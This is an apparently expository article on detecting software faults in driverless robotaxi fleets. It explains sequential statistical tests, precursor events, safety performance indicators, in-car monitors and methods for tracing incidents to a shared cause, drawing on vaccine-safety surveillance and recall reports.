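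Suppose the weekly counts alternate between 0 and 1 while the software is sound, averaging 0.5, and between 1 and 2 once the fault is active, averaging 1.5. The maximized test runs for 80 weeks with a critical value of 3.775, and the chart has a threshold of 5.

| Fault begins | Wald's test | Maximized test | Cumulative sum chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first week | Alarm after 6 weeks | Alarm after 6 weeks | Alarm after 10 weeks |
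| After 10 normal weeks | None; test ends in week 7 | Alarm 10 weeks after the fault begins | Alarm 10 weeks after the fault begins |
| After 40 normal weeks | None; test ends in week 7 | Alarm 16 weeks after the fault begins | Alarm 10 weeks after the fault begins |

The maximized test slows down because it adds up everything since monitoring began. After 40 normal weeks, it has counted 20 incidents against 20 expected, and these dilute any new excess, this time over time rather than across types. The chart discards its quiet history, so its delay in detecting the fault stays the same however long the fleet has driven without it. However, the chart has a higher chance of a false alarm over the 80 weeks, up to about 10% compared with 5% for the maximized test.

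To detect a fault introduced by a new release, the operator can restart the maximized test on the day of the release. But each restart adds another 5% chance of a false alarm, and a fleet with weekly releases would never collect enough data between restarts. The chart is better for a fault that could become active at any time, such as when winter comes or the fleet enters a new city.

### Waiting for a minimum number of incidents

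Over a period with 20 expected incidents, the maximized test can raise an alarm after a single incident if it comes early enough, which at 0.5 expected incidents a week means within about three hours of the start. Kulldorff and Silva examined requiring a minimum number of incidents before an alarm. Ruling out very early alarms uses less of the 5% allowance, so the critical value can be lower for the rest of the period. With a minimum of four incidents, the critical value falls from 3.63 to 3.18.

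They calculated the results exactly, without simulation. The table converts their delays to weeks for an incident type that normally occurs 0.5 times a week and is monitored for 40 weeks.

| Minimum incidents | Chance of detecting a doubled rate | Average delay, doubled rate | Average delay, tenfold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 13.9 weeks | 4 days |
| 3 | 93.6% | 13.2 weeks | 5 days |
| 6 | 94.8% | 13.1 weeks | 8 days |
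| 10 | 95.7% | 13.9 weeks | 14 days |

Requiring a modest minimum number of incidents before an alarm slightly improves both detection and speed when the incident rate doubles. Kulldorff and Silva suggest a minimum of three to six, or four for anyone who wants a single number. When the rate rises tenfold, a high minimum delays the alarm by several days, which matters more on the road than the small gain for a doubled rate. Kulldorff and Silva also consider an alarm after one event inappropriate for vaccines already in use. A robotaxi operator should still act on a single grave incident, but through a separate rule based on severity.

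Small increases are very hard to detect. If an alarm requires at least three incidents, a 40-week monitoring plan has only a 49% chance of detecting a 50% rise. A 200-week plan has a 98% chance, but the average delay is about 57 weeks, and by then the operator has probably replaced the software many times.

Kulldorff and Silva also found no reason to wait for more data before monitoring. If an operator starts only once three incidents would be expected, it takes more than six weeks on average to detect a quadrupled incident rate, instead of about three. Operators should therefore start counting from the first mile of a release.

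### How many incidents to expect

The tests depend on an accurate value of μ, the expected count. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* notes that the maximized test treats the normal rate as known without error. If an operator believes the normal rate is 0.5 a week when it is really 0.75, the error has the same effect on the test as a 50% rise in the rate. By Kulldorff and Silva's figures, the chance of a false alarm over 40 weeks is then 45% instead of 5%.

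In an early test, Vaccine Safety Datalink researchers compared an older whooping cough vaccine with a newer one that earlier studies had found to cause fewer seizures. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, the older vaccine appeared safer. The raw data showed strong trends in recorded seizures over time, most likely because the participating sites had become better at collecting data. Changes in reporting can affect fleet data too. Since June 2025, federal rules have no longer required operators to report many trivial contacts, so a fall in reports after that date does not show that the software improved.

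Expected counts must also scale with exposure, so if a fleet doubles its mileage, the expected count and the chart's allowance must both double. An operator knows its mileage, but outsiders often have to estimate it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates about 300 million autonomous miles driven in the United States by the end of 2025, by interpolating between Waymo's announced milestones and dividing by Waymo's assumed share of the total. Its two estimates of that share, 49% and 68%, would on their own give about 350 million and 250 million miles.

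Jang's figures for the four Waymo cities show how a poor mileage estimate can distort the test. Austin had 74 crashes in an estimated 7.29 million miles. At the four-city average of 5.59 crashes per million miles, about 41 would be expected, and the maximized test would score 10.9, far above any critical value in use. But Jang divided recent mileage among the cities according to their shares of all miles ever driven. Austin's service is the newest of the four, so its share of recent miles was probably larger and its crash rate is probably overestimated. Streets and traffic also differ between cities, so a fleet-wide average is a poor basis for the expected count in any one city.

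Mileage is only a rough measure of exposure. Zhao and colleagues distinguish a failure rate per mile from a probability of failure per trip or per scenario, and the probability suits faults with a definite trigger. Suppose an error around school buses causes 26 incidents over a 36-week school year. That averages 0.5 a week over the full year but 0.72 a week in term time. A test based on the yearly average would show incidents 44% above the expected rate every September. If the operator measures exposure by encounters with school buses instead, the expected number of incidents is close to zero in July and rises automatically when school starts. Encounters are harder to count than miles because the software has to recognise the trigger, and the fault may be a failure to recognise it.

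Some faults are already present when the operator measures the fleet's normal collision rate. Waymo's cars hit 16 gates and chains in two years, and they probably had this weakness from the beginning of that period. A test against the fleet's own history treats such collisions as normal and may never raise an alarm, so the expected count has to come from a target instead. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, provides one, the risk estimate made at release. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf et al., 2025) describes the standard as requiring monitoring in the field, which includes checking whether that estimate was accurate.

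The operator may later have to correct the incident count, for example when a reviewer finds that another driver caused a collision. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* shows that wrongly included events increase the false-alarm rate, but overlooked events added later do not. Its method adjusts the critical count for the number of wrongly included events.

Bursts distort these tests too. The maximized test assumes that incidents are independent, so if two incidents were expected, seven cars entering the same closed lane in an afternoon would give the same score as seven unrelated cases. When looking for scattered faults, it makes sense to count each shared occasion once and leave the number of cars involved to the burst alarm.

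### Many types of incident at once

An operator that watches 100 types of incident with a 5% false-alarm chance each should expect five false alarms over the monitoring period. With the cumulative sum chart, a threshold of 5 gives up to seven false alarms a year across 100 types. Raising the threshold to 7 cuts the total to fewer than one a year, because each additional point makes false alarms about three times rarer. In the example series, the higher threshold delays the alarm by only two weeks, from 10 weeks to 12. Correcting for many types therefore adds little delay in detecting a fault that triples the rate.

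The correction assumes the analyst chose the types before looking at the data. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo warn in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that more data makes it easier to try many analyses and report only those that reach significance. They recommend setting the reporting window beforehand as well. A window covering one software version isolates that version, but the version may never drive enough miles for a firm result. A rolling window over recent miles mixes versions but keeps up with the current fleet. A window over all miles driven has the most data but responds least to anything new.

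Scanlon and colleagues also suggest that crash types over-represented among automated cars may point to weaknesses in the software. This approach needs no mileage because it compares the mix of crashes, but the mix can mislead. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang compared only crashes serious enough to involve an injury, an airbag or a towed vehicle. Reversing crashes at first looked 10.3 times as common among automated cars as among human drivers. But operators tow an automated car that cannot resume driving itself, even after slight damage. When Jang counted a tow only if the other vehicle needed it, no reversing crashes remained.

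A crash type's share of the total can also rise because other crashes become rarer. If a fleet improves and its other crashes fall from 100 a month to 50, a type that stays at two crashes a month nearly doubles its share, even though the fault hasn't changed.

### Failure rates that depend on driving conditions

Sequential tests answer a yes-or-no question, whether the rate has risen. A Bayesian analysis instead starts with an estimate of the rate and revises it as miles and incidents accumulate. For counts, the simplest version treats the earlier knowledge as if it were additional driving:

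estimated rate = (earlier incidents + new incidents) / (earlier miles + new miles)

Suppose an operator gives its earlier knowledge the same weight as observing one incident in 10 million miles, for ordinary weather and for heavy rain separately. The fleet then drives 38 million miles in ordinary weather with two incidents, and 2 million in heavy rain with three. The estimate becomes 0.06 incidents per million miles in ordinary weather (3/48) and 0.33 in heavy rain (4/12). A single rate for all weather would be 0.12 (6/50), which would hide the difference.

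In the example, the analysis also gives a 78% probability that the rate in heavy rain exceeds 0.2 per million miles, and a 0.4% probability that it does in ordinary weather. An operator could decide in advance to restrict driving in any condition where this probability passes, say, 75%. Such a rule still needs testing for false alarms, because repeated checks make it more likely that the probability will pass the limit by chance.

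The weak point is the estimate's dependence on earlier knowledge. If that knowledge counted as only one incident in 1 million miles, the same road data would give an estimate of 1.33 incidents per million miles in heavy rain, four times higher.

Popov applies this approach to a fleet by estimating a rate for each condition from all the cars' data, then combining those rates with how often each car meets each condition. In one of Popov's invented examples, five cars drive 100 miles each, and one of them has an accident in a certain condition. For a car that has driven nine miles in that condition without an accident, the estimated risk is 0.25% per mile from its own record and 0.32% from the fleet's. A manufacturer could then warn only the owners whose driving mix makes the risk too high, instead of recalling every car. For a robotaxi operator, the same calculation gives the expected count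 for each city, which the sequential tests need.

Popov assumes that experience in one condition provides no information about another. Jang's insurance model instead shares information across cities and software versions. The estimated rate for each depends partly on its own record and partly on the overall average, with more weight on its own record when there is more data. In a simpler classical version of the calculation, Austin's own record gets a weight of only 12%, so its estimated rate drops from 10.15 to 6.12 crashes per million miles.

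Sharing keeps an insurer from overreacting to a few crashes, but it can make faults harder to find, because the estimated effect of a fault that occurs only in Austin would shrink towards the average along with the noise. There is even less data for individual software versions. The federal reports list only three Waymo versions over the whole period, although Waymo updates its software much more often. The largest group, one version in Phoenix in one quarter, had only a few dozen crashes.

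### Which methods have been tried on automated cars

The Bayesian approach has been tried on real crash reports only for insurance pricing, in Jang's model. Popov's examples are all invented.

Researchers have tested the cumulative sum chart on driving data, but they applied it to the errors of individual predictions rather than to incident counts. In *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the software predicts how other road users will move, and the chart tracks its prediction errors. In one example, the situation became unfamiliar at step 490 of the recording, and the chart raised an alarm at step 504. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses different thresholds for different driving modes and detects changes sooner at the same or a lower false-alarm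 rate. These charts work within a single drive, so the results suggest that the method can handle driving data but provide little evidence about how it would perform on weekly incident counts across a fleet.

The maximized test and the minimum number of incidents come from medicine, where they have worked well. No published study appears to have applied them to incidents in a driverless fleet, although operators may do so internally. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial of the test on six years of records from about eight million insured people. The test found four of five known links between drugs and side effects, and it raised no alarm for two control drugs for which the researchers expected no effect. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes the use of monthly tests to look for vaccine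 side effects in past Korean records.

Fleet operators could copy the idea of controls. If a new release should not affect how often other drivers hit parked robotaxis, a simultaneous rise in those collisions suggests a problem with mileage or reporting. The rest is harder to copy, mainly because driving software changes while operators monitor it and a vaccine does not.

### Total harm and preventable harm

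Most published work on the safety of automated cars compares their crash rate with that of human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. To make the records comparable, the researchers read every crash narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the count as 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

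Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, argued in response that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by a viral video or an isolated incident, Smart Cities Dive reports. That is the right way to judge whether robotaxis make roads safer overall, because a fleet with a known fault can still cause far less harm than the drivers it replaces.

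But an overall rate shows almost nothing about a single fault. Suppose one fault had caused ten of the 64 crashes. Without it, Waymo's rate would have been 73% below the human rate instead of 68%, and both figures look excellent. Faults that have caused no collision do not affect the rate at all, including the one that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses.

Overall rates are also slow to arrive. Scanlon and colleagues note that human crash data often arrives many months, and sometimes more than a year, after the year it covers. Teoh and colleagues consider their method of reading narratives unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the present data collection system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

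Monitoring by fault has the opposite weakness. It can make a safe fleet look dangerous, because each fault it finds is a reason to restrict driving and it does not count the crashes the fleet avoids. The invented fault causes 0.2 crashes per million miles. If the operator stopped its whole service and human drivers drove the same miles, crashes per million miles would rise from 1.28 to 4.06. Even if half of the robotaxi miles were empty and did not need replacing, human drivers would have about 2.03 crashes for every million miles the robotaxis would have driven, 0.75 more than the robotaxis with the fault. Stopping the fleet would then do several times more harm than the fault, so it is better to restrict driving only in the conditions that trigger the fault.

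## Signals that come more often than crashes

The tests for scattered faults are slow because the incidents they count are rare. An operator can speed them up by also counting precursor events, which are more frequent and less harmful than crashes and may have the same causes. For example, a car that detects a pedestrian late might avoid a collision by braking hard, but the same delay could cause a collision on another day. Safety engineers call counts of such events leading indicators and counts of crashes lagging indicators.

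The idea is older than automated driving. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) mentions guidelines that the US Federal Highway Administration published in the 1980s for counting "traffic conflicts", near misses that observers recorded by hand.

### How much time a precursor saves

Suppose a type of crash normally occurs 0.5 times a week and a fault triples the rate. If crashes then occur at exactly the new average rate, the maximized test reaches a score of 3.77, roughly its alarm threshold in the earlier examples, after just under six weeks. If a precursor occurs 50 times as often and its rate also triples, the test reaches that score after the same number of events, which takes about 20 hours. The threshold should be somewhat higher for the precursor because more events are expected in the same monitoring period, but it rises slowly with the expected number of events.

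The saving shrinks quickly if the precursor rate rises by a smaller proportion than the crash rate. The table assumes a precursor that normally occurs 25 times a week.

| Rise in the precursor | Time to reach a score of 3.77 |
|---|---|
| Triples | 20 hours |
| Doubles | 3 days |
| 50% | 10 days |
| 20% | 8 weeks |
| 10% | 31 weeks |

A 20% rise in the precursor takes longer to detect than a tripling of crashes. The two take equally long to detect when the precursor rises by about 24%. This is a problem for hard braking because most hard stops have nothing to do with any one fault. If a fault adds five hard stops a week to the usual 25, the total rises by only 20%. But if the operator counts only hard stops for pedestrians at night, which normally number five a week, the same fault doubles the count and the test detects it in about two weeks.

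Precursors are especially useful while a new release runs on a small part of the fleet. In the earlier example, a week on 5% of the cars had only a 2% chance of exposing a fault that causes one crash per 10 million miles. If the fault also causes 50 precursor events for every crash, that week has a 63% chance of producing at least one precursor event. A single event is of little use, though, unless a reviewer can tell that it is unusual.

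### Events an operator can count

No fleet can upload everything its sensors record. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 426 gigabytes per kilometre for a Waymo car. At that rate, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would record about 2.7 billion gigabytes in that time. The operator therefore has to decide in advance which events make a car save a recording, and this choice determines which faults the operator can find.

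| Precursor event | How the operator learns of it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | The car logs deceleration above a set limit | Hazards the car never reacts to |
| Small gap to another road user | The car's sensors measure distance and closing speed | Road users the sensors or software overlook |
| Traffic violation | Software compares the car's path with the map, signs and signals | Temporary rules the software misreads |
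| Emergency or fallback stop | The car logs each stop | Errors that do not trigger a stop |
| Request for remote assistance | The operator's server logs each request | Situations the software wrongly classifies as clear |
| Disagreement between software modules | An onboard program compares their outputs | Errors the modules share |
| Rider complaint | The app, or a call to customer service | Empty trips, and dangers riders do not notice |
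| Police citation | Notice from the police or a court | Places without officers or cameras |
| Public video | Social media and news reports | Quiet streets, and errors that look normal from outside |

Signals logged by the car or the server arrive quickly, but most of them depend on the same software that may be at fault. Reports from riders, police officers and bystanders come late and unevenly, but they are valuable because they don't depend on that software. The cameras on Austin's school buses are valuable for the same reason.

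A count can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. If a new release is programmed to request confirmation from remote staff less often, the count falls whether or not the cars drive better. A power cut raises the count, as happened in San Francisco.

Disagreements between modules can be detected without a human observer. In a thesis with the chipmaker NXP, *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation*, Selva Kumar (2024) ran two driving programs side by side in the driving simulator CARLA and compared the objects they detected, their position estimates and their planned paths. The comparison exposed tailgating and inconsistent position estimates, but it also produced false alarms, for instance when one program counted objects on the sidewalk. In another scene, the comparison could not reveal a mistake because both programs failed to detect the same bicycle.

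### Whether precursors predict crashes

Li and colleagues cite two conditions, from earlier research on near-crashes, that a frequent event should meet to be a useful signal. It should have a similar causal mechanism to crashes, and the two should be strongly correlated in frequency. Their study tests the second condition for hard braking by human drivers.

The data came from cars using Google's Android Auto in September 2025 and from ten years of crash records in California and Virginia. Of the short road segments studied, 18 times as many had hard-braking events as had reported crashes. After the researchers allowed for road type, lanes, ramps and bends, segments with more hard braking also had more crashes in both states. One busy merge between two Bay Area freeways had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and drivers there braked hard over 70 times as often as on the average California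 freeway.

But the link was much stronger in Virginia than in California. The model's coefficient for the logarithm of the hard-braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If these are natural logarithms, a segment with twice as much hard braking has about 17% more crashes in Virginia and only 1.4% more in California, other things being equal. Both effects are statistically significant, but the California one is too small to help much in predicting crashes.

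The study also compares places, whereas a fleet operator needs to compare one week with the next. A badly designed ramp causes hard braking and crashes for years, so the correlation between the two across places is little help in judging whether a sudden rise in braking points to a software fault. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, because their braking and crash data come from different periods, the relationship holds only for fairly stable factors such as road layout.

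Measures of small gaps have a similar weakness. A common one is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) points out that many events with a time to collision under 1.5 seconds end safely, and that the correlation with crashes varies with the context, the threshold and the study design. It concludes that such measures are reliable for ranking events by severity but not for estimating absolute risk. Ranking may be enough for an operator that only wants to know whether its cars are doing worse than last month.

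However, this comparison assumes that the relationship between precursor and crash stays the same, and a software update can change it. For example, a release that brakes earlier and harder for a half-hidden pedestrian would increase hard braking and reduce collisions. Traffic Technology Today reports that automated vehicles have not yet produced enough data to establish the exact links between precursors and crashes, and that some measures may apply differently to them than to human drivers. It also reports that the most widely used measure is the disengagement, in which control passes from the software to a person. This measure is harder to apply to a driverless fleet, which has nobody in the car to take over.

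When an operator finds a fault by other means, it can check whether any of its precursor counts had risen beforehand. A count that stayed flat before several known faults probably deserves less weight. This check is also a reason to keep counting crashes. *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, recommends using leading and lagging indicators together.

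### Safety performance indicators

A large operator could track hundreds of counts, so it needs a rule for deciding which ones require a response. One approach starts from the safety case, which is the developer's written argument, with evidence, that the system is safe for a particular use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, calls for safety performance indicators (SPIs) that show whether that argument still holds on the road.

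Koopman and Aaron Kane give a stricter definition in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). An SPI is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a specific claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the argument or the car. A 1% miss rate for one camera is not an SPI, because other sensors may detect the objects it misses. Cornering smoothness is not one either, unless the safety case relies on it.

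Often only data from the whole fleet can show that a safety claim has been violated. For example, a safety case might allow one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week covers that distance in about 15 weeks. If incidents occur at exactly the allowed rate, the chance of two or more in that time is 26%, and the chance of four or more is 2%. One incident therefore does not disprove the claim, but four are strong evidence against it. If the operator checks the count every week, it needs a sequential test.

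BMW similarly reviews fallback stops around the clock and has preset criteria for shutting down an area. Werling and colleagues explain that BMW reviews these stops because its risk assessment treats frequent ones as relevant to safety. The framework allows for the possibility that developers missed a hazard or made a wrong assumption, and that the mix of traffic situations may change over time, possibly because of the automated cars themselves.

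A fallback stop is a good precursor because it is unambiguous and the car records it without a reviewer's judgement. But it occurs only when the system detects that it cannot continue, so BMW's team has no stop to examine when a car misreads the road and carries on.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) applies SPIs to a construction cone detector. The claim is that the detector performs well enough, and the initial evidence is a test in which it found 2,334 of 2,440 cones (95.66%). A violation is any camera frame in which the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Confidence in the claim rises gradually over groups of ten frames without violations and drops at once when there is a violation.

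The method deliberately departs from ordinary statistics so that confidence drops immediately. Simply adding ten new frames, two of them violations, to the original test results would lower the success rate only from 95.66% to 95.59%, which would hardly reveal a serious problem on the current road. In one simulated scene, the detector missed several cones, probably because others hid them, and confidence fell sharply and then recovered slowly. To avoid unstable reactions, Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only if a drop persists over a minimum number of observations.

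They tested the method only in simulation, and the indicator would not work on a road in its current form because it needs the true number of cones, which the simulator supplies. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, describe the same problem with pedestrians. The rate of missed detections may be the most important quantity to monitor, but a car cannot measure it while driving. Engineers have to use substitutes, such as the perception model's uncertainty or the disagreement between several models. Darkness, weather and speed also affect perception, and a car can measure those directly.

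### Monitors inside the car

An in-car monitor is a separate program that watches the driving software and raises an alarm when it finds signs of trouble. Its main purpose is to protect that car, but the operator can also count its alarms across the fleet as precursor events.

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) describes a monitor that reads the messages passing between perception, prediction, planning and control. It uses the last five sets of messages, about a quarter of a second of driving, to estimate the risk of a collision within the next three seconds. The model is small, with about 25,000 parameters, and takes 2.49 milliseconds per estimate on an ordinary processor, which is fast enough for a car that updates its controls every 50 to 100 milliseconds.

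The researchers tested the monitor on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the CARLA simulator. They used two scenarios, a highway where other cars cut in and a junction where the car had to cross traffic without a protected signal. The monitor warned before all 25 highway collisions, a median of 4.2 seconds ahead, and before 98 of the 99 junction collisions, a median of 2.8 seconds ahead. At the junction, a simple time-to-collision rule caught every collision but warned only 1.1 seconds ahead.

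Those results are less impressive once the false alarms are included. The published precision figures imply that the monitor also raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 highway runs that ended without a collision and in 26 of the 33 such junction runs. With a stricter threshold, it raised false alarms in only four of the 33 junction runs but missed 35 of the 99 collisions. The monitor was also trained to predict collisions within three seconds, but its median warning came 4.2 seconds ahead. So in at least half of the highway collisions, the first warning came at a moment the researchers had labelled safe, and some of the warnings may have been correct by chance.

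A high rate of false alarms makes a new fault harder to detect from a fleet's alarm count. If nine in ten alarms are false, a fault that triples the genuine ones raises the total by only 20%, and an increase of that size takes eight weeks to detect at 25 alarms a week. Ordinary driving is calmer than these scenarios and would probably cause fewer false alarms per mile, but it also has far fewer collisions to predict.

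EvoEye's main novelty is that it improves the monitor using the monitor's own errors. It searches for simulated situations similar to those the monitor judged wrongly, runs them and retrains the monitor on the results. After six hours of this, the monitor detected 31% of the dangerous moments it had previously missed on the highway and 48% at the junction. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that simulation cannot fully reproduce real sensors and traffic.

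Aslam and colleagues have tested their design on real vehicles. Several different perception models process the same scene, and a vote excludes any model whose output differs too much from the rest. A second monitor looks for objects unlike anything in the training data. If it finds one, the car switches to a simpler method without machine learning, which groups lidar points and classifies the groups by size and shape. Either monitor can trigger a recording, and the car alerts a remote control centre if it cannot resolve the problem. The recordings help with finding faults because they preserve the conflicting outputs along with the raw sensor data.

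Companies also use onboard monitors. Schubert and colleagues mention Zoox's "robot monitor", which keeps an overall assessment of the vehicle's hardware and software. Such a system is well suited to finding a failing sensor, but it may miss a perception model that misreads a sign while otherwise running normally.

Most monitors also report only whether the car has crossed a limit, not the probability of failure, as *CUBICS* (2026) points out. The operator then has to work out from its own records how often such an alarm precedes an incident. A monitor that intervenes needlessly also makes the service worse, so *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) measures a monitor's gain in safety against the resulting loss of availability.

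### Faults that produce no warning in the car

Some errors produce no braking, fallback stop or request for help because the software assigns high confidence to a wrong result. The freeway work-zone entries of April and May 2026 may be an example, since a car that does not recognise a closed lane would not slow down for it. This is an inference because Waymo's recall report does not include braking data.

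If the cause was the other error Waymo suggested, giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards, the car may have detected the cones and still planned a path between them. A program that compared planned paths with detected cones could have flagged the conflict, even if the car never braked. The first error would look the same from outside but leave no such evidence in the car's data.

The entries were precursor events, because none led to a recorded collision and the first came eight days before the first burst. For this fault, the useful signal was a traffic violation, and the difficulty was detecting it without relying on the software that had caused it.

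Information from outside the car can also help detect faults. An operator could compare its cars' routes with the closures that road agencies publish and review every trip that crosses one. It could also compare cars with one another, since a car that drives through a lane where the previous ten detected cones has probably made a mistake. Other drivers' reactions can reveal mistakes too. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) lists late or abrupt manoeuvres that force other road users to react as accident precursors. A robotaxi that pulls out in front of an oncoming car may register nothing unusual, but its sensors can still record the other car braking.

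Reviewing random samples of uneventful driving would find only common errors. If a fault causes a car to enter a closed lane once per million miles, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would make the error four times a week, but reviewers who checked one mile in a thousand would see it about once every five years. Waymo's automated critic covers far more driving than human reviewers could, and it may have an advantage over the car if it can use what the sensors recorded later in the trip. For example, excavators parked half a mile further on are good evidence that the lane was closed. But if the critic learned from the same kind of data as the driving software, it may also treat the closed lane as open.

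## Recognising that different incidents share a cause

Every test described so far counts events of one type, so it works only if all the events caused by a fault have the same label. Crash records usually sort incidents by outcome, such as "hit an object" or "blocked traffic". One fault can have several outcomes, so each category may contain too few of its incidents to raise an alarm.

### Six incidents in four categories

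Suppose a new release mistakes a delivery truck's lowered tail lift (the platform that raises and lowers cargo) for flat road. Over eight weeks, two cars hit a lift. Two others brake at the last moment, and the drivers behind run into them. One swerves over the centre line, and one stops too close to the lift to steer around it and blocks the street. The fleet also has unrelated incidents of each kind. The table gives the score in the maximized sequential test, which raises an alarm when the score reaches about 3.7.

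| Category | Expected in eight weeks | Observed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit an object | 6 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Hit from behind | 10 | 12 | 0.19 |
| Crossed the centre line | 4 | 5 | 0.12 |
| Blocked traffic | 5 | 6 | 0.09 |
| All four categories together | 25 | 31 | 0.67 |
| Any incident at a lowered tail lift | 1 | 6 | 5.75 |

The six incidents are well above the threshold when counted as a separate group, but neither the total nor any outcome category comes near it.

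### Trigger, decision and outcome

Engineers can find such a group by describing each incident's trigger, the software's decision and the outcome. In all six cases, the trigger is a lowered lift and the decision is to plan a path through it. Only the outcome varies, depending on how late the car corrects itself and who is behind it.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a fault by its trigger and the car's decision, so the description doesn't depend on any particular collision. Zoox stated that when a car was stopped or moving slower than 0.5 metres per second and a person was lying right beside it, the car might in rare cases drive on without continuing to detect the person.

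Sorting incidents by outcome can also group different faults together. On 26 August 2025, a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), Zoox then looked for similar events in its field data until 5 December and found 62 unnecessary lane crossings, but knew of no collisions with oncoming vehicles. The crossings had several root causes, including mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. An update on 7 November addressed only some of these causes, and the cars needed another on 19 December. Zoox had to count the crossings from each cause separately, not just in total, to tell which causes an update had removed.

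### Forming a hypothesis

A useful hypothesis is precise enough to prove wrong. "The car plans a path through a lowered tail lift" predicts what should happen when the lift is up, but "the car has trouble with trucks" is too vague to test.

Whoever reports an incident often suggests a cause, and investigators may fixate on it. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Volvo's driverless mining trucks that guards against this. It removes the reporter's theory from the description of the incident and gives it to only one of up to five AI analysts. The others work from a neutral description of the symptoms and a shared timeline of the truck's recording, and can search the code and logs. The analysts use different methods, such as a fault tree, which works back from a failure to the combinations of events that could have produced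 it. A hypothesis ranks higher if several analysts reach it separately, though they all run on language models and may make the same mistakes.

The system's top three hypotheses included the faulty file in 10 of 12 past incidents, compared with 8 for a single AI agent with the same model and tools. The system's median cost was $8.69 per incident, compared with $0.94 for the single agent. In one case, the single agent followed a misleading theory from the reporter. In another, only the analyst that had seen the reporter's theory produced a fully correct explanation, so discarding such theories would also be a mistake.

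Explaining a failure was harder than locating it. One human expert accepted a top-three explanation in nine cases and the other in only four. This is a problem for grouping incidents, because people who disagree about why one incident happened will probably disagree about whether it shares a cause with another.

### Replaying a log with one element changed

Engineers can test a hypothesis about the cause of an incident by replaying its log in simulation with one element changed. If a truck's lowered tail lift caused the car's mistake, the car should plan a normal path when they raise the lift, but still make the mistake when they change only the truck's colour.

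*Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) applies the idea by removing each object in turn from a scene in the CARLA simulator and measuring how the driving changes. Removal can mislead when two objects have the same effect. In an example from *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026), a car is about to turn left at a junction and two objects each force it to stop. If engineers removed one, the car would still wait for the other, so neither would seem to matter. That study therefore starts with an empty scene and adds one object at a time.

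Adding objects one at a time misses triggers that need two things at once, such as Koopman's example of a road worker holding a stop sign. Delta debugging, a standard technique that Shaw and colleagues describe, handles combinations better. It repeats a failed test with different parts of the input removed until only the parts needed for the failure remain.

If the software fails in one replay out of a hundred, engineers need to run each variation about 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

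A replay also becomes inaccurate once the simulated car does something the real one did not, because the cameras never recorded the resulting view. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) examines whether AI models can predict what the front camera would have recorded if, for example, the car had braked earlier. The prediction has to fit that particular drive, not just look plausible. The original recording is often enough for grouping incidents, because engineers mainly want to know what the software decided before the simulated car's path diverged from the real one.

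*Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) reports that Waymo has used a similar method on test drives. When a safety driver took over, Waymo simulated what would have happened without the takeover and disregarded it if the result was harmless. That makes sense for judging how dangerous the cars are, but an engineer looking for a shared cause should keep the harmless cases, because they can contain the same wrong decision as a crash.

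### Searching the logs for harmless cases

For every tail-lift incident, there may be many occasions when a car planned a path through a tail lift but corrected itself in time. If engineers can find these occasions, they will have much more data on the fault than the incidents alone provide.

Several research tools search driving logs for a situation described in plain language. *RefAV* (2025) provides a benchmark of 10,000 such descriptions. According to *SMc2f* (2026), RefAV uses a language model to turn the description into a short program, built from ready-made functions, that filters the recorded movements of road users. The search must determine whether the situation occurs in a log, when it starts and ends, and who takes part.

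The benchmark covers 1,000 logs of 15 seconds each, or just over four hours of driving. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week at an average of 20 mph produces 200,000 hours, so searching its logs requires a first filter that takes little compute, such as keeping only streets with loading bays.

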